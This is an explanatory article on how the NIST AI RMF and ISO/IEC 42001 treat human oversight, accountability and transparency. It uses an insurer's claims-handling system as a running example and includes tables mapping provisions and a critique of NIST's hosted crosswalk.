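# Human oversight in the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001: how general clauses become sector controls

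## The two frameworks and what a mapping is

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001 are general documents on how organisations should manage artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first in 2023, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the second the same year. Both apply to organisations of any size in any industry, and both call for some human oversight of AI systems. Neither specifies who should do the overseeing, so a bank, hospital or public agency that adopts one has to decide that itself or follow the rules of its own sector.

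An insurer that has adopted the AI RMF might buy a system that reads each incoming claim and recommends paying it, refusing it or passing it to an investigator. One line in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) reads, "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". The Playbook, NIST's companion set of suggested actions, gives the manager in charge only a little more guidance. It advises organisations to write down the requirements, roles and responsibilities for overseeing a system in use.

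So the manager has to decide. Does a person read every claim, or only the proposed refusals? Is that person an experienced claims handler or whoever happens to be free? How long does the handler get for each file, and can the handler reverse a refusal or merely flag it? If the system starts refusing every claim from one postcode on a Saturday night, who can switch it off? The insurer could answer with a team of senior handlers or with one trainee and a tick-box, and either way it would have defined and documented a process. (The word "assessed" gives a little more grip, but the insurer also designs the assessment.)

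### The NIST framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce the AI RMF. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government.

The core of the NIST AI RMF has four functions. GOVERN covers the organisation's policies, roles and culture. MAP covers the setting of a particular system and the people it may affect, MEASURE covers testing and monitoring, and MANAGE covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories, the smallest numbered units. The 72 subcategories are split across the functions as follows: 19 under GOVERN, 18 under MAP, 22 under MEASURE and 13 under MANAGE. MAP 3.5 is the subcategory that troubles the insurer.

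A subcategory describes a state of affairs that should hold, which NIST calls an outcome. Most of GOVERN, for example, consists of statements that certain policies, roles or training exist. An outcome in this sense is seldom something that happens to a claimant.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for following it. Users may apply all the subcategories or choose among them, and NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". The framework does not set a risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. The insurer needs one to design its oversight, because it cannot decide how much checking is enough until it decides how many wrong refusals it will accept. NIST advises users to follow criteria already set by their sector, profession or regulator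 and, where there are none, to define a reasonable tolerance.

This permissiveness has a limit. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* states that when a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Somebody must therefore be able to stop the system, though the organisation still has to work out who.

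### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Management system* (2023), covers the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation directs its work with AI. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, which use the verb "shall".

For the insurer, Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 would work roughly as follows. The company determines its role in relation to the claims system and decides what the management system covers (Clause 4). Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (Clause 5). Staff assess the risks, carry out an impact assessment of how the system may affect claimants and other individuals, groups and society, and select measures in response (Clause 6). The company then provides competent people and keeps records (Clause 7), carries out what it planned (Clause 8), audits itself and reports the results to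 top management (Clause 9), and corrects any failures to conform (Clause 10). ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security follow the same sequence, since management-system standards share a common structure, including the clause numbers.

Annex A adds 38 reference controls under nine objectives, numbered A.2 to A.10. Annex B gives guidance on each control under the same number, so B.9.3 explains A.9.3. The insurer need not adopt all 38. Clause 6.1.3 lays down a procedure instead:

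1. The organisation determines which controls its own risks call for.
2. It compares them with Annex A to make sure that it has missed nothing necessary.
3. It adds any controls that it needs and Annex A lacks.
4. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, with its reasons for including some controls and leaving out others.

Designated managers must then approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains.

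The clearest practical difference from the AI RMF is that an outside body can audit an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001 and certify it. Adoption is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Two insurers with the same certificate may have quite different controls, because each selects its own. The Statement of Applicability, which records that selection, therefore reveals more about oversight than the certificate does. Outsiders may not see the selection, though, because the standard requires the organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

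People often say that the AI RMF governs risk-management outcomes and ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's management system, which is broadly right, although many NIST outcomes are themselves facts about the organisation. With the AI RMF, the insurer checks whether particular results hold for its claims system. With ISO/IEC 42001, it checks whether it has standing processes for setting such aims, finding out whether it has met them, and correcting any failures. An insurer could satisfy either document while its handlers approve bad refusals without proper scrutiny. ISO/IEC acknowledge this limit in a note to their definition of a control, where they write that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect."

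### Mapping, controls, crosswalks and profiles

Mapping a framework means finding which provisions of one document correspond to those of another, then working out what people would have to do in their daily work to satisfy them. This is different from NIST's MAP function, in which an organisation identifies the context and risks of an AI system.

That job produces a control. ISO/IEC define the term broadly, as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", which covers both written policies and locked doors. For oversight, it is more useful to define a control narrowly, as a specific, checkable measure that an organisation carries out to manage a risk. "A senior handler reads every proposed refusal above £5,000 within two working days and may reverse it" is a control in this sense, because an auditor can check a month's files to see whether it happened. "We are committed to meaningful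 human oversight" does not qualify, because it specifies no action that an auditor could check.

A crosswalk is a table that lists which provisions of one document correspond to which provisions of another. NIST hosts one between the AI RMF and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One row matches the subcategory on keeping an inventory of AI systems (GOVERN 1.6) with five entries from Annex B on documenting resources such as data, tools, computing power and staff. These provisions overlap, but the insurer could document every resource behind its claims system and still have no list of the AI tools its marketing department has bought. A row in a crosswalk is therefore a good reason to look at the other provision, but weak evidence that an organisation that meets one also meets the other.

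A profile adapts the AI RMF to a sector, technology or use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as an implementation of the functions, categories and subcategories for a particular setting, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. NIST published a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026. A profile is closer to daily work than the framework, but the organisation still has to turn it into controls.

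Two further terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must act before an AI output takes effect, as when a handler has to approve each refusal letter before it is sent. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when the insurer pays small claims automatically and a supervisor monitors the totals. The first arrangement takes staff time for every output. The second is far cheaper at high volume, but some outputs will have taken effect before anyone reacts, which is tolerable for a £60 payment and much less so for a cancelled policy. An insurer may well want both, for different kinds of claim.

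Neither label indicates whether the person catches errors. A handler who approves 400 refusals a day is formally in the loop, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that handler a weak safeguard. NIST cautions that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings and often see them as more objective than humans.

### Oversight, accountability and transparency

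Policy documents tend to mention these three together, and it is easy to treat them as one virtue. They are separate things.

Human oversight is the set of arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Overriding means replacing or rejecting a single output, while stopping means taking the whole system out of use. A handler may well be able to override an output but not stop the system. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body answers for what the system does. NIST describes transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so.

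NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI includes "accountable and transparent" as a single entry but has no entry for oversight. Oversight appears in the subcategories, as work that an organisation has to arrange, and that work goes badly without accountability and transparency.

Transparency gives a human overseer something to check. If the handler's screen shows only a claim number and the word "refuse", the handler can only agree or guess. If it also shows the policy wording, the claimant's documents and the ground for refusal, the handler can check the refusal. The NIST AI RMF similarly says that explainability (an account of the mechanisms by which a system operates) and interpretability (what its output means given the system's purpose) help the people who operate or oversee a system. But how much information overseers need depends on the power they are supposed to exercise,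 and not all of them need an account of the mechanism. The supervisor on Saturday night, for example, could do a decent job with a count of refusals by postcode and an alarm.

A lack of accountability is harder to see, because nothing is missing from the screen. The same handler could have all the documents and disagree with the system. But if a reversal takes twenty minutes of paperwork, the handler's manager counts claims closed per hour, and nobody has to explain a wrong refusal, most people in that position would soon stop disagreeing. NIST acknowledges that organisations need accountability mechanisms, clear roles and suitable incentives for risk management to work, and that "Use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes". Accountability also depends on transparency, because people can't properly answer for a decision that no one can reconstruct.

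Transparency and accountability do not in turn depend on human oversight. The insurer could publish its refusal rates and name a director who answers for them, and still have no employee look at a claim before the system settles it.

Responsibility is also divided between the firm that supplies the claims system (the provider) and the insurer that uses it (the deployer). The NIST AI RMF notes that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, and deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer never considered. The provider can build a "reject" button and put the evidence next to it, but only the insurer can appoint the handler, allow enough time for each file and decide what happens after a disagreement. Partly because of this division, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine its role early on. The role can affect which requirements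 and controls apply to it.

### Current status of the two texts

NIST is revising the AI RMF. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces the revision without giving a date, and no public draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A notice above the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) gives one reason for the revision: the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

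That matters for oversight because one of the main subcategories on the subject, GOVERN 3.2, sits under a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. GOVERN 3.2 covers roles and responsibilities for overseeing AI systems. NIST could keep its wording but move it, in which case every crosswalk and internal policy that cites the old number would need correcting. The new version number will give some idea of the scale of the change, since NIST reserves a new first digit for major revisions and would label a minor one 1.1. Version 1.0 remains in use until the new version is released. NIST had already planned a review with formal public input by 2028.

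ISO/IEC 42001 is still in its first edition. Some catalogues also list an "ISO/IEC 42001:2025", but the version that Slovenia's standards institute issued in November 2025 is a national adoption of the 2023 text, with identical content. The two frameworks may diverge slightly on climate change, one of the subjects in the Action Plan, because Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it.

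Since the White House issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence (SI)" instead of "AI", so a draft that NIST (2026) released in November discusses attacks on "SI systems". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves older documents unchanged. "SI" in a recent federal document therefore covers the same systems as "AI" in the AI RMF.

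## What the clauses require on oversight, accountability and transparency

Both frameworks spread human oversight across many provisions instead of giving it its own chapter. The NIST AI RMF covers it in at least ten subcategories across all four functions, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers it in two clauses, a dozen Annex A controls and some guidance in Annex B. The insurer's manager, who began with MAP 3.5, would have to turn to MANAGE 2.4 for anything about switching off the claims system.

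Each NIST subcategory is a sentence or two long. Most of the practical content is in the Playbook, which adds background, suggested actions and questions for the organisation to answer in writing. Organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. NIST will update the Playbook after it revises the framework.

### Who answers for the system: GOVERN 2.1, 2.3 and 3.2

Under GOVERN 2.1, an organisation documents the roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risk and makes them clear to its staff. NIST's Playbook lists a dozen functions that may need a written role, including the board, procurement and "oversight functions". Two other suggestions would probably help the insurer more. One is to manage testing separately from development, so that the people who built a system don't also decide whether it passed. The other is to write policies that counteract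 market incentives, such as pressure to close claims quickly. NIST also suggests recording who is ultimately responsible for the AI's decisions and whether that person knows the system's purpose and limits.

GOVERN 2.3 is the only one of the ten that specifies a rank. It makes executive leaders responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. An executive at the insurer can't read every refusal letter, so somebody lower down needs the power to reverse one. The subcategory doesn't cover that step, but NIST suggests in the Playbook that management delegate power, resources and authorisation to each level of the management chain. NIST also notes that some organisations give a designated officer a budget and staff for the purpose.

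GOVERN 3.2 addresses the insurer's problem most closely. It calls for policies and procedures that define and differentiate people's roles in "human-AI configurations" and in oversight. A human-AI configuration is a way of dividing work between people and a system, but NIST uses the term in two senses. The Playbook entry for MAP 3.4 describes a range from fully manual to fully autonomous, in which a system may decide alone, defer to an expert or supply an extra opinion. One suggested action for GOVERN 3.2 uses the term for AI systems that organisations treat as members of a mostly human team. The broad sense is more useful to the insurer because its claims system is not treated as a team member.

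NIST also wants organisations to distinguish people who oversee a system from people who use it, but some roles are hard to classify. The supervisor who watches the weekly refusal rate is an overseer. The handler who approves each refusal looks like a user, but is also the only person who sees an individual refusal before it reaches the claimant. If the insurer classes the handler only as a user, it may teach the handler to use the system but not to look for mistakes. The Playbook suggests proficiency standards for operating tasks and for oversight tasks, and the handler needs to meet both.

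### What people need to know: MAP 2.2 and 3.4

Under MAP 2.2, the organisation documents the system's knowledge limits, meaning the conditions beyond which its outputs are unreliable, and how people may use and oversee those outputs. The documentation must be sufficient to help people make decisions, so a technical manual that handlers cannot follow would arguably fail.

Suppose the provider trained the system on burglary and fire claims, and the insurer now wants to use it for floods. NIST suggests documenting the settings that fall outside the intended use, which here would include floods. It also suggests testing the human-AI configuration under nearly real conditions and checking whether end users interpret the outputs correctly. The insurer could give ten handlers old files and ask them what "refuse, 0.71" means. If half of them read it as a 71% chance of fraud when it is a score for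 missing paperwork, the insurer has found a problem that accuracy testing on the model alone would not reveal.

Under MAP 3.4, the organisation defines, assesses and documents processes for making operators and practitioners proficient with the system's performance and trustworthiness, including relevant technical standards and certifications. NIST's example of a practitioner is a doctor, who brings knowledge of medicine rather than data science. NIST sees the challenge as using that knowledge without replacing it.

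The suggested actions are more demanding. They include training materials on the system's known limitations and procedures for certifying people to operate it in defined settings. NIST also mentions selective adherence, the tendency of people to follow a system's advice mainly when it fits their existing beliefs. One question in the Playbook is whether staff have the training to detect and manage bias in data, which is a lot to expect of a claims handler. A more reasonable standard would be for the handler to know which kinds of claim the system tends to get wrong and to leave the statistics to someone else.

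### Designing the oversight: MAP 3.5

MAP 3.5 adds one condition to the wording that so troubled the manager: the processes for human oversight must accord with the organisation's own policies under GOVERN. A weak policy therefore produces a weak process that still satisfies the subcategory. In the Playbook, NIST suggests six actions:

1. Identify and document which features and capabilities of the system require human oversight, given its setting and risks.
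2. Establish oversight practices that follow the organisation's policies.
3. Develop training materials on the system's performance, context of use, limitations and negative impacts, with suggested warning labels.
4. Include the relevant people in prototyping and testing, under conditions similar to those of actual use.
5. Evaluate the oversight practices for validity and reliability, and test them again after extensive changes.
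6. Verify that the model's documents describe its mechanisms in terms that oversight staff can interpret and use to make informed decisions.

The fifth is the most valuable because it treats oversight as something that might not work. For the insurer, validity would presumably mean that handlers catch bad refusals, and reliability would mean that two handlers with the same file reach much the same answer. NIST sets no pass mark for either, but it says that in high-stakes settings it is vitally important to evaluate how effective the oversight procedures are before deployment. The Playbook's reading list for this subcategory includes Ben Green's article on the flaws of policies that require human oversight.

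None of the six actions covers how long a handler should have for each file, how many files one handler can take, or the authority to reverse an output. The closest item in the Playbook entry is a question about the "delegation of authorities" among staff, which the insurer could answer truthfully by writing that it delegates no authority to handlers.

### Records and appeals: MEASURE 2.8, MEASURE 3.3 and MANAGE 4.1

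Under MEASURE 2.8, the organisation examines and documents the risks associated with transparency and accountability. The clause is general, but NIST's Playbook turns it into the most concrete record-keeping in the set. NIST suggests documenting how much oversight specified people give to the system's outputs, and keeping statistics on overrides, complaints, response times and the results of adjudication. It also suggests tracking policy exceptions, escalations, and the "go" and "no-go" decisions of accountable people.

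With those figures the insurer could find out that one office reverses 6% of refusals and another reverses none. The figures would not explain the difference. The second office may have easier claims, or it may have handlers who click "approve" without reading, and someone would have to open the files to find out. (The Playbook also suggests measuring how often people override the system under MEASURE 4.2, a subcategory on whether the system performs consistently as intended.)

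The roles described so far belong to people who work for the insurer or its supplier, but MEASURE 3.3 also involves the claimant. Under this clause, the organisation establishes processes for end users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and uses the results in its evaluation of the system. According to the Playbook entry, as reproduced on the compliance site myctrl.tools, the people who build and run a system may not see many of its effects. The suggested actions include measuring how well error reporting works and analysing the type, rate and results of appeals.

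MEASURE 3.3 does not require a different person to review an appeal, though a claimant might expect this. An insurer could send every appeal back to the handler who approved the refusal, or run it through the same system again, and take six months to do so. This would be poor practice, but it would be compatible with the wording.

MANAGE 4.1 lists appeal and override among the things a post-deployment monitoring plan should include. An appeal is started by the person affected, while an override is started by someone with the authority to replace the output. The insurer needs both, because many claimants will never appeal a wrong refusal and many handlers will never hear from those who do. This is the only one of the ten subcategories that includes the word "override". Yet none of the nine actions NIST suggests for it in the Playbook concerns appeals or overrides. They cover such matters as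 red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), dataset changes and incident sharing.

### Stopping the system: MANAGE 2.4

If a system starts refusing every claim from one postcode, overriding the refusals one at a time is too slow. For such cases, MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. It also calls for the organisation to assign responsibility for these actions to people who understand their responsibilities. NIST uses "supersede" to mean bypassing the system, for example by sending all claims to human handlers while the system stays idle.

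The condition about intended use is oddly narrow. It doesn't cover a system that refuses valid claims because the insurer set it up to save money, since that system is working as intended. NIST's Playbook lists a wider range of reasons to withdraw a system, including risks above the organisation's tolerance, breaches of legal requirements, and an approaching danger that nobody can fix in time.

The Playbook gives good advice on what to do before and after switching a system off. NIST advises organisations to set thresholds in advance, keep backup arrangements, and work out which other systems depend on the one being stopped. Afterwards, they should preserve the evidence, look for the root cause, and apply set criteria before putting the system back into use. The backup is the hard part for the insurer. If it has let most of its handlers go since it bought the system, the supervisor can still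 switch the system off, but there will be too few handlers left to process the claims.

The subcategory requires only that somebody has responsibility for stopping the system. The clearest wording on authority is in the Playbook's questions on decommissioning under GOVERN 1.7, where NIST suggests documenting who receives a concern about the system and whether that person has "authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". A manager who wanted to take a single question from the Playbook could reasonably choose that one.

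### Roles and competence in ISO/IEC 42001: Clauses 5.3 and 7.2

ISO/IEC 42001 looks firmer than the NIST AI RMF because its clauses use "shall". Under Clause 5.3, top management must ensure that people in relevant roles have responsibilities and authorities, and that the organisation knows about them. The clause specifies two authorities that top management must assign, one for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and one for reporting to top management on its performance. Authority over the claims system itself, including the power to reverse a refusal, falls under the general phrase "relevant roles", and the insurer decides which roles are relevant.

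Clause 7.2 requires the organisation to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, and to ensure that they have it through education, training or experience. Where they fall short, the organisation must act and then evaluate whether the action worked. It must also keep evidence. ISO uses this standard wording across its management-system standards, so nothing in it is specific to AI, but an auditor can still use it. If the insurer has decided that handlers must be able to recognise a wrong refusal, the auditor can ask for proof that they can.

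These clauses barely mention oversight itself. ISO/IEC 42001 lists "AI governance and oversight professionals" as a kind of AI producer in a note to Clause 4.1 on the roles an organisation might have.

### The Annex A controls

The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* lists the titles of all 38 controls in Annex A, and none contains the phrase "human oversight". Annex A therefore has no counterpart to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which is entirely about human oversight. An organisation that already knew it wanted an oversight arrangement could assemble one from the controls in Annex A.

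A.3.2 covers defining and allocating roles and responsibilities for AI. A.3.3 adds a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system at any stage of the system's life. A.3.3 may be the most important control in the annex for a claims handler who believes that the system is refusing valid claims and that their manager doesn't want to know. The guidance for this control, in B.3.3, includes confidentiality and protection from reprisals.

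Two controls concern the running of the system. Under A.6.2.6, the organisation defines and documents what continuing operation requires, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Under A.6.2.8, it decides when the system should keep event logs, at a minimum while the system is in use. These logs would let the insurer reconstruct what happened on Saturday night. However, they need not record what the handler did, and without that the insurer can't tell whether someone checked a refusal or accepted it without checking.

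The four controls in A.8 cover transparency towards people outside the team that runs the system:

- A.8.2: the organisation gives users the information they need.
- A.8.3: interested parties, a term that includes people affected by the system, can report adverse impacts.
- A.8.4: the organisation has a plan for telling users about incidents.
- A.8.5: the organisation determines and documents what it is obliged to report to interested parties.

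"Users" in A.8.2 and A.8.4 are the people who work with the system, so at the insurer they are mainly the handlers. The guidance in B.8.2 gives examples of what to tell them, including how and when to override the system. Claimants depend on A.8.3 and A.8.5. A.8.3 lets them report harm but, unlike MEASURE 3.3, does not cover appeals against the decision that caused it.

Under A.9, the organisation documents its processes for using AI responsibly (A.9.2), sets objectives for responsible use (A.9.3), and ensures that people use the system as intended and in line with its documentation (A.9.4). A.10.2 covers the division of responsibilities among the organisation, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. For example, the insurer and its provider would use A.10.2 to settle which of them watches for a fall in accuracy after an update.

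### The guidance in B.9.3

The fullest treatment of human oversight in ISO/IEC 42001 is in B.9.3, the guidance on objectives for responsible use, and it is easy to miss. The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body with its own AI testing framework, matched its four items on human agency and oversight to the life-cycle controls in A.6.2 and none to A.9. NIST's crosswalk also omits B.9.3 from the row for MAP 3.5.

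B.9.3 begins with general aims, such as fairness, accountability, transparency and safety, and recommends that the organisation set up mechanisms to achieve the ones it chooses. It then recommends deciding at which stages of a system's life to build in meaningful human oversight. For example, human reviewers with the authority to override the system's decisions can check its outputs. Staff can monitor performance, including accuracy, and report concerns about outputs or about a decline in the system's ability to produce correct ones. The organisation can also consider whether automated decision-making is appropriate for the purpose.

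The impact assessment can help show how much oversight a system needs. The people who oversee the system should be trained, and should understand its instructions and their own duties.

This covers more of the insurer's questions than MAP 3.5 does, because one sentence provides for both a reviewer and the authority to override. But a handler with thirty seconds per file would satisfy it as well as one with thirty minutes, and it has no equivalent of NIST's suggestion to test whether the oversight works. BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft of ISO/IEC 42105, covers oversight at greater length.

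### What an organisation must do, should do and may ignore

The AI RMF is voluntary throughout, so the question of what binds an organisation arises mainly with ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO documents use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility. ISO/IEC 42001 labels both Annex A and Annex B "normative", which means only that they form part of the standard proper, not that they are equally binding. How binding each sentence is depends on its verb and on Clause 6.1.3.

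An insurer that wants to conform must meet Clauses 5.3 and 7.2. It must also compare its controls with those in Annex A and consider any Annex A controls that are relevant to treating its risks. It must consider the guidance in Annex B but need not follow it. The Annex A controls also use "shall", but each one binds the insurer only once the insurer has included it in its Statement of Applicability.

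ISO/IEC 42001 allows a control to be left out if the risk assessment did not find it necessary, or if external requirements do not demand it or make an exception. The insurer can exclude a control altogether or only for particular systems. It might reasonably drop A.8.3 for a tool that sorts incoming post. Dropping it for the claims system would be much harder to defend, because the Statement of Applicability has to reflect all the risks the insurer has identified, and these ought to include wrongful refusal. But the insurer carries out the risk assessment and sets the criteria for acceptable risk, so it will need fewer controls if it doesn't look for many risks.

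The insurer must justify excluding a control, but not departing from the guidance. It could therefore include A.9.3, write down some objectives for responsible use, read B.9.3, and still give no handler the authority to override anything. That authority is only an example within a recommendation, attached to a control that the insurer could have excluded. An auditor who objected would have to find a breach elsewhere, perhaps in a risk that the insurer had identified but not treated.

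CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the 2023 text. National standards bodies in CEN's member countries have to adopt the standard, but companies do not.

### Which questions each provision answers

The table below covers each provision separately. A dash means that the provision itself gives no answer, not even a general one. "The organisation" does not count as an answer to who acts, because it is the subject of nearly every provision. The table omits the Playbook and all of Annex B except B.9.3.

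Of the 150 cells, 93 are empty. The records column has the most entries, with 15, and the competence column has the fewest, with three. MAP 3.5, the subcategory on human oversight, has one entry, for a written process. Only MANAGE 4.1 and B.9.3 include the power to override an output, and only MANAGE 2.4 includes the power to stop a system. B.9.3 has entries in five of its six cells, more than any other row, but it is guidance. Eight rows have an entry under "when", but none of those entries is a deadline.

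| Provision | Who acts | Power | Information | Competence | When | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | Individuals and teams | — | Lines of communication | — | — | Written roles |
| GOVERN 2.3 | Executive leaders | Decide on AI risks | — | — | — | — |
| GOVERN 3.2 | Roles the organisation defines | — | — | — | — | Policies and procedures |
| MAP 2.2 | Relevant AI actors | — | Knowledge limits; how people may use and oversee outputs | — | When making decisions | System documentation |
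| MAP 3.4 | Operators and practitioners | — | — | Proficiency with the system | — | Written processes |
| MAP 3.5 | — | — | — | — | — | Written processes |
| MEASURE 2.8 | — | — | — | — | — | Written account of risks |
| MEASURE 3.3 | End users and affected communities | Report problems; appeal | — | — | — | Evaluation metrics |
| MANAGE 2.4 | People with assigned responsibility | Bypass, disengage or deactivate | — | — | When results do not fit the intended use | — |
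| MANAGE 4.1 | Users and other AI actors | Appeal; override | — | — | After deployment | Monitoring plan |
| Clause 5.3 | Top management and its appointees | Ensure conformity; report to the top | Notice of who holds which role | — | — | — |
| Clause 7.2 | People whose work affects AI performance | — | — | Education, training or experience | — | Evidence of competence |
| A.3.2 | Roles the organisation defines | — | — | — | — | — |
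| A.3.3 | — | Report concerns | — | — | Throughout the life cycle | — |
| A.6.2.6 | — | — | System and performance monitoring | — | During operation | Written operating needs |
| A.6.2.8 | — | — | — | — | At least while in use | Event logs |
| A.8.2 | — | — | What users need | — | — | — |
| A.8.3 | Interested parties | Report adverse impacts | — | — | — | — |
| A.8.4 | — | — | Incidents, for users | — | — | Written plan |
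| A.8.5 | — | — | What interested parties must receive | — | — | Written obligations |
| A.9.2 | — | — | — | — | — | Written processes |
| A.9.3 | — | — | — | — | — | Written objectives |
| B.9.3 (guidance) | Human reviewers and other oversight staff | Override; report concerns | Instructions and documentation | Training in the instructions and their duties | Life-cycle stages the organisation chooses | — |
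| A.9.4 | — | — | Intended use and documentation | — | — | — |
| A.10.2 | The organisation, partners, suppliers, customers, third parties | — | — | — | Across the life cycle | — |

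## How clauses are matched across frameworks

If the insurer already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its manager could use a crosswalk to find the ISO provisions that match MAP 3.5 and see how much of the work the company has already done. The crosswalk that NIST hosts has at least one ISO entry for each of the 72 subcategories, but its entries on human oversight are unreliable.

### Where the crosswalk comes from

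NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists Microsoft as the provider of this crosswalk. NIST posts crosswalks that users of the AI RMF submit, after its staff check each one. A listing does not mean that NIST endorses the other document, or that either document fully covers the other. A crosswalk must accurately reflect the contents of the AI RMF, but NIST sets no such condition for the other document, so a wrong ISO clause number could pass the check.

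Microsoft based its crosswalk on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), which was open to a vote from 6 October to 1 December 2023. The main clauses kept their numbers and titles in the standard published on 18 December, so the use of a draft does little harm here. The crosswalk for ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management, was also based on a final draft but has since been revised. The US standards committee INCITS/AI supplied the new version in August 2025, and NIST's list marks the original as superseded.

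### Three rows on oversight

The table below lists the ISO entries for three of the oversight subcategories. GOVERN 3.2 covers oversight roles, MAP 3.5 covers oversight processes, and MANAGE 2.4 covers the means of taking a system out of use.

| ISO/IEC 42001 entry | Subject | GOVERN 3.2 | MAP 3.5 | MANAGE 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | Competence | Yes | — | — |
| B.3.2 | Roles and responsibilities | Yes | — | — |
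| B.4.6 | Human resources | Yes | — | — |
| B.5.3 | Records of impact assessments | Yes | — | — |
| B.6.1.3 | Processes for responsible design and development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B.6.2.7 | Technical documentation | — | Yes | Yes |
| B.8.2 | Documentation and information for users | — | Yes | Yes |
| B.9.3 | Objectives for responsible use | Yes | — | — |
| B.9.4 | Intended use | — | — | Yes |

The entries for GOVERN 3.2 are mostly about people, which suits a subcategory on roles. Those for MAP 3.5 are about design and documents. B.6.1.3 reasonably belongs there, since someone has to design oversight into a system, but it is more useful to the provider than to an insurer that bought the system ready-made. MANAGE 2.4 has the same three entries plus B.9.4, which also makes sense because nobody can tell whether a system has departed from its intended use until that use is defined.

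Clause 7.2, on competence, is the only requirement in the table. The other eight entries come from Annex B, which is guidance, so an ISO certificate does not show that the insurer has done what MAP 3.5 or MANAGE 2.4 describes.

### How much the rows overlap

The Jaccard index measures how similar two rows are by dividing the number of entries they share by the number of distinct entries in the two rows combined. It is 0 when the rows share no entries and 1 when they are identical.

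MAP 3.5 and MANAGE 2.4 share three entries out of four, so their overlap is 3/4. GOVERN 3.2 shares one entry out of eight with MAP 3.5 and one out of nine with MANAGE 2.4.

In the crosswalk, the row closest to the one for MAP 3.5 is the row for MANAGE 2.4, although one would expect it to be the row for GOVERN 3.2. MAP 3.5 and GOVERN 3.2 both deal with setting up oversight, and an organisation can satisfy either largely on paper, whereas MANAGE 2.4 calls for a shutdown that works.

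Suppose the insurer has a design procedure from its provider, a technical manual and a set of instructions for handlers. Its compliance team checks these against the crosswalk and marks MAP 3.5 as covered. It then finds the same three entries under MANAGE 2.4, adds a statement of intended use and marks that as covered too. The manual may well explain how to switch the system off, but the supervisor on Saturday night also needs the authority to do it, an account with the right permissions and a way to handle claims afterwards.

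Both rows omit B.9.3, although it contains the recommendation on human reviewers who can override the system. ISMS.online's *A.9 Use of AI Systems*, a compliance vendor's guide, also links objectives for responsible use to human oversight mechanisms. The crosswalk lists B.9.3 in seven other rows, including one on security and resilience (MEASURE 2.7), but not under MANAGE 4.1, the subcategory that mentions appeal and override.

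A manager who looked up only MAP 3.5 would therefore miss the most useful ISO guidance on the subject, which is listed under both GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 2.2. MAP 2.2 has the same entries as MAP 3.5, except that B.9.3 replaces B.6.1.3.

The fractions are only a rough guide because the lists are so short. Adding B.9.3 to the row for MAP 3.5 would lower its overlap with MANAGE 2.4 from 3/4 to 3/5 and double its overlap with GOVERN 3.2 to 1/4. Clauses with identical rows can also impose different duties. MAP 1.2, on diverse and interdisciplinary teams, and MAP 3.4, on the proficiency of operators, have an overlap of 1 because both list only 7.2 and B.4.6, but a diverse project team doesn't prove that the handlers know how to use the claims system.

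### Errors in the labels

In the row for GOVERN 3.2, the crosswalk labels B.3.2 "Management review inputs". According to a note in the published standard, B.3.2 gives guidance on roles and responsibilities. Management review inputs are covered in Clause 9.3.2, which had the same number in the final draft, so a numbering change after that draft does not explain the mistake.

Either the number or the title must be wrong. The title is more likely to be wrong, because GOVERN 3.2 is about roles and the crosswalk labels B.3.2 correctly in the row for GOVERN 2.1. The overlap figures are the same either way, since neither provision appears in the other two rows.

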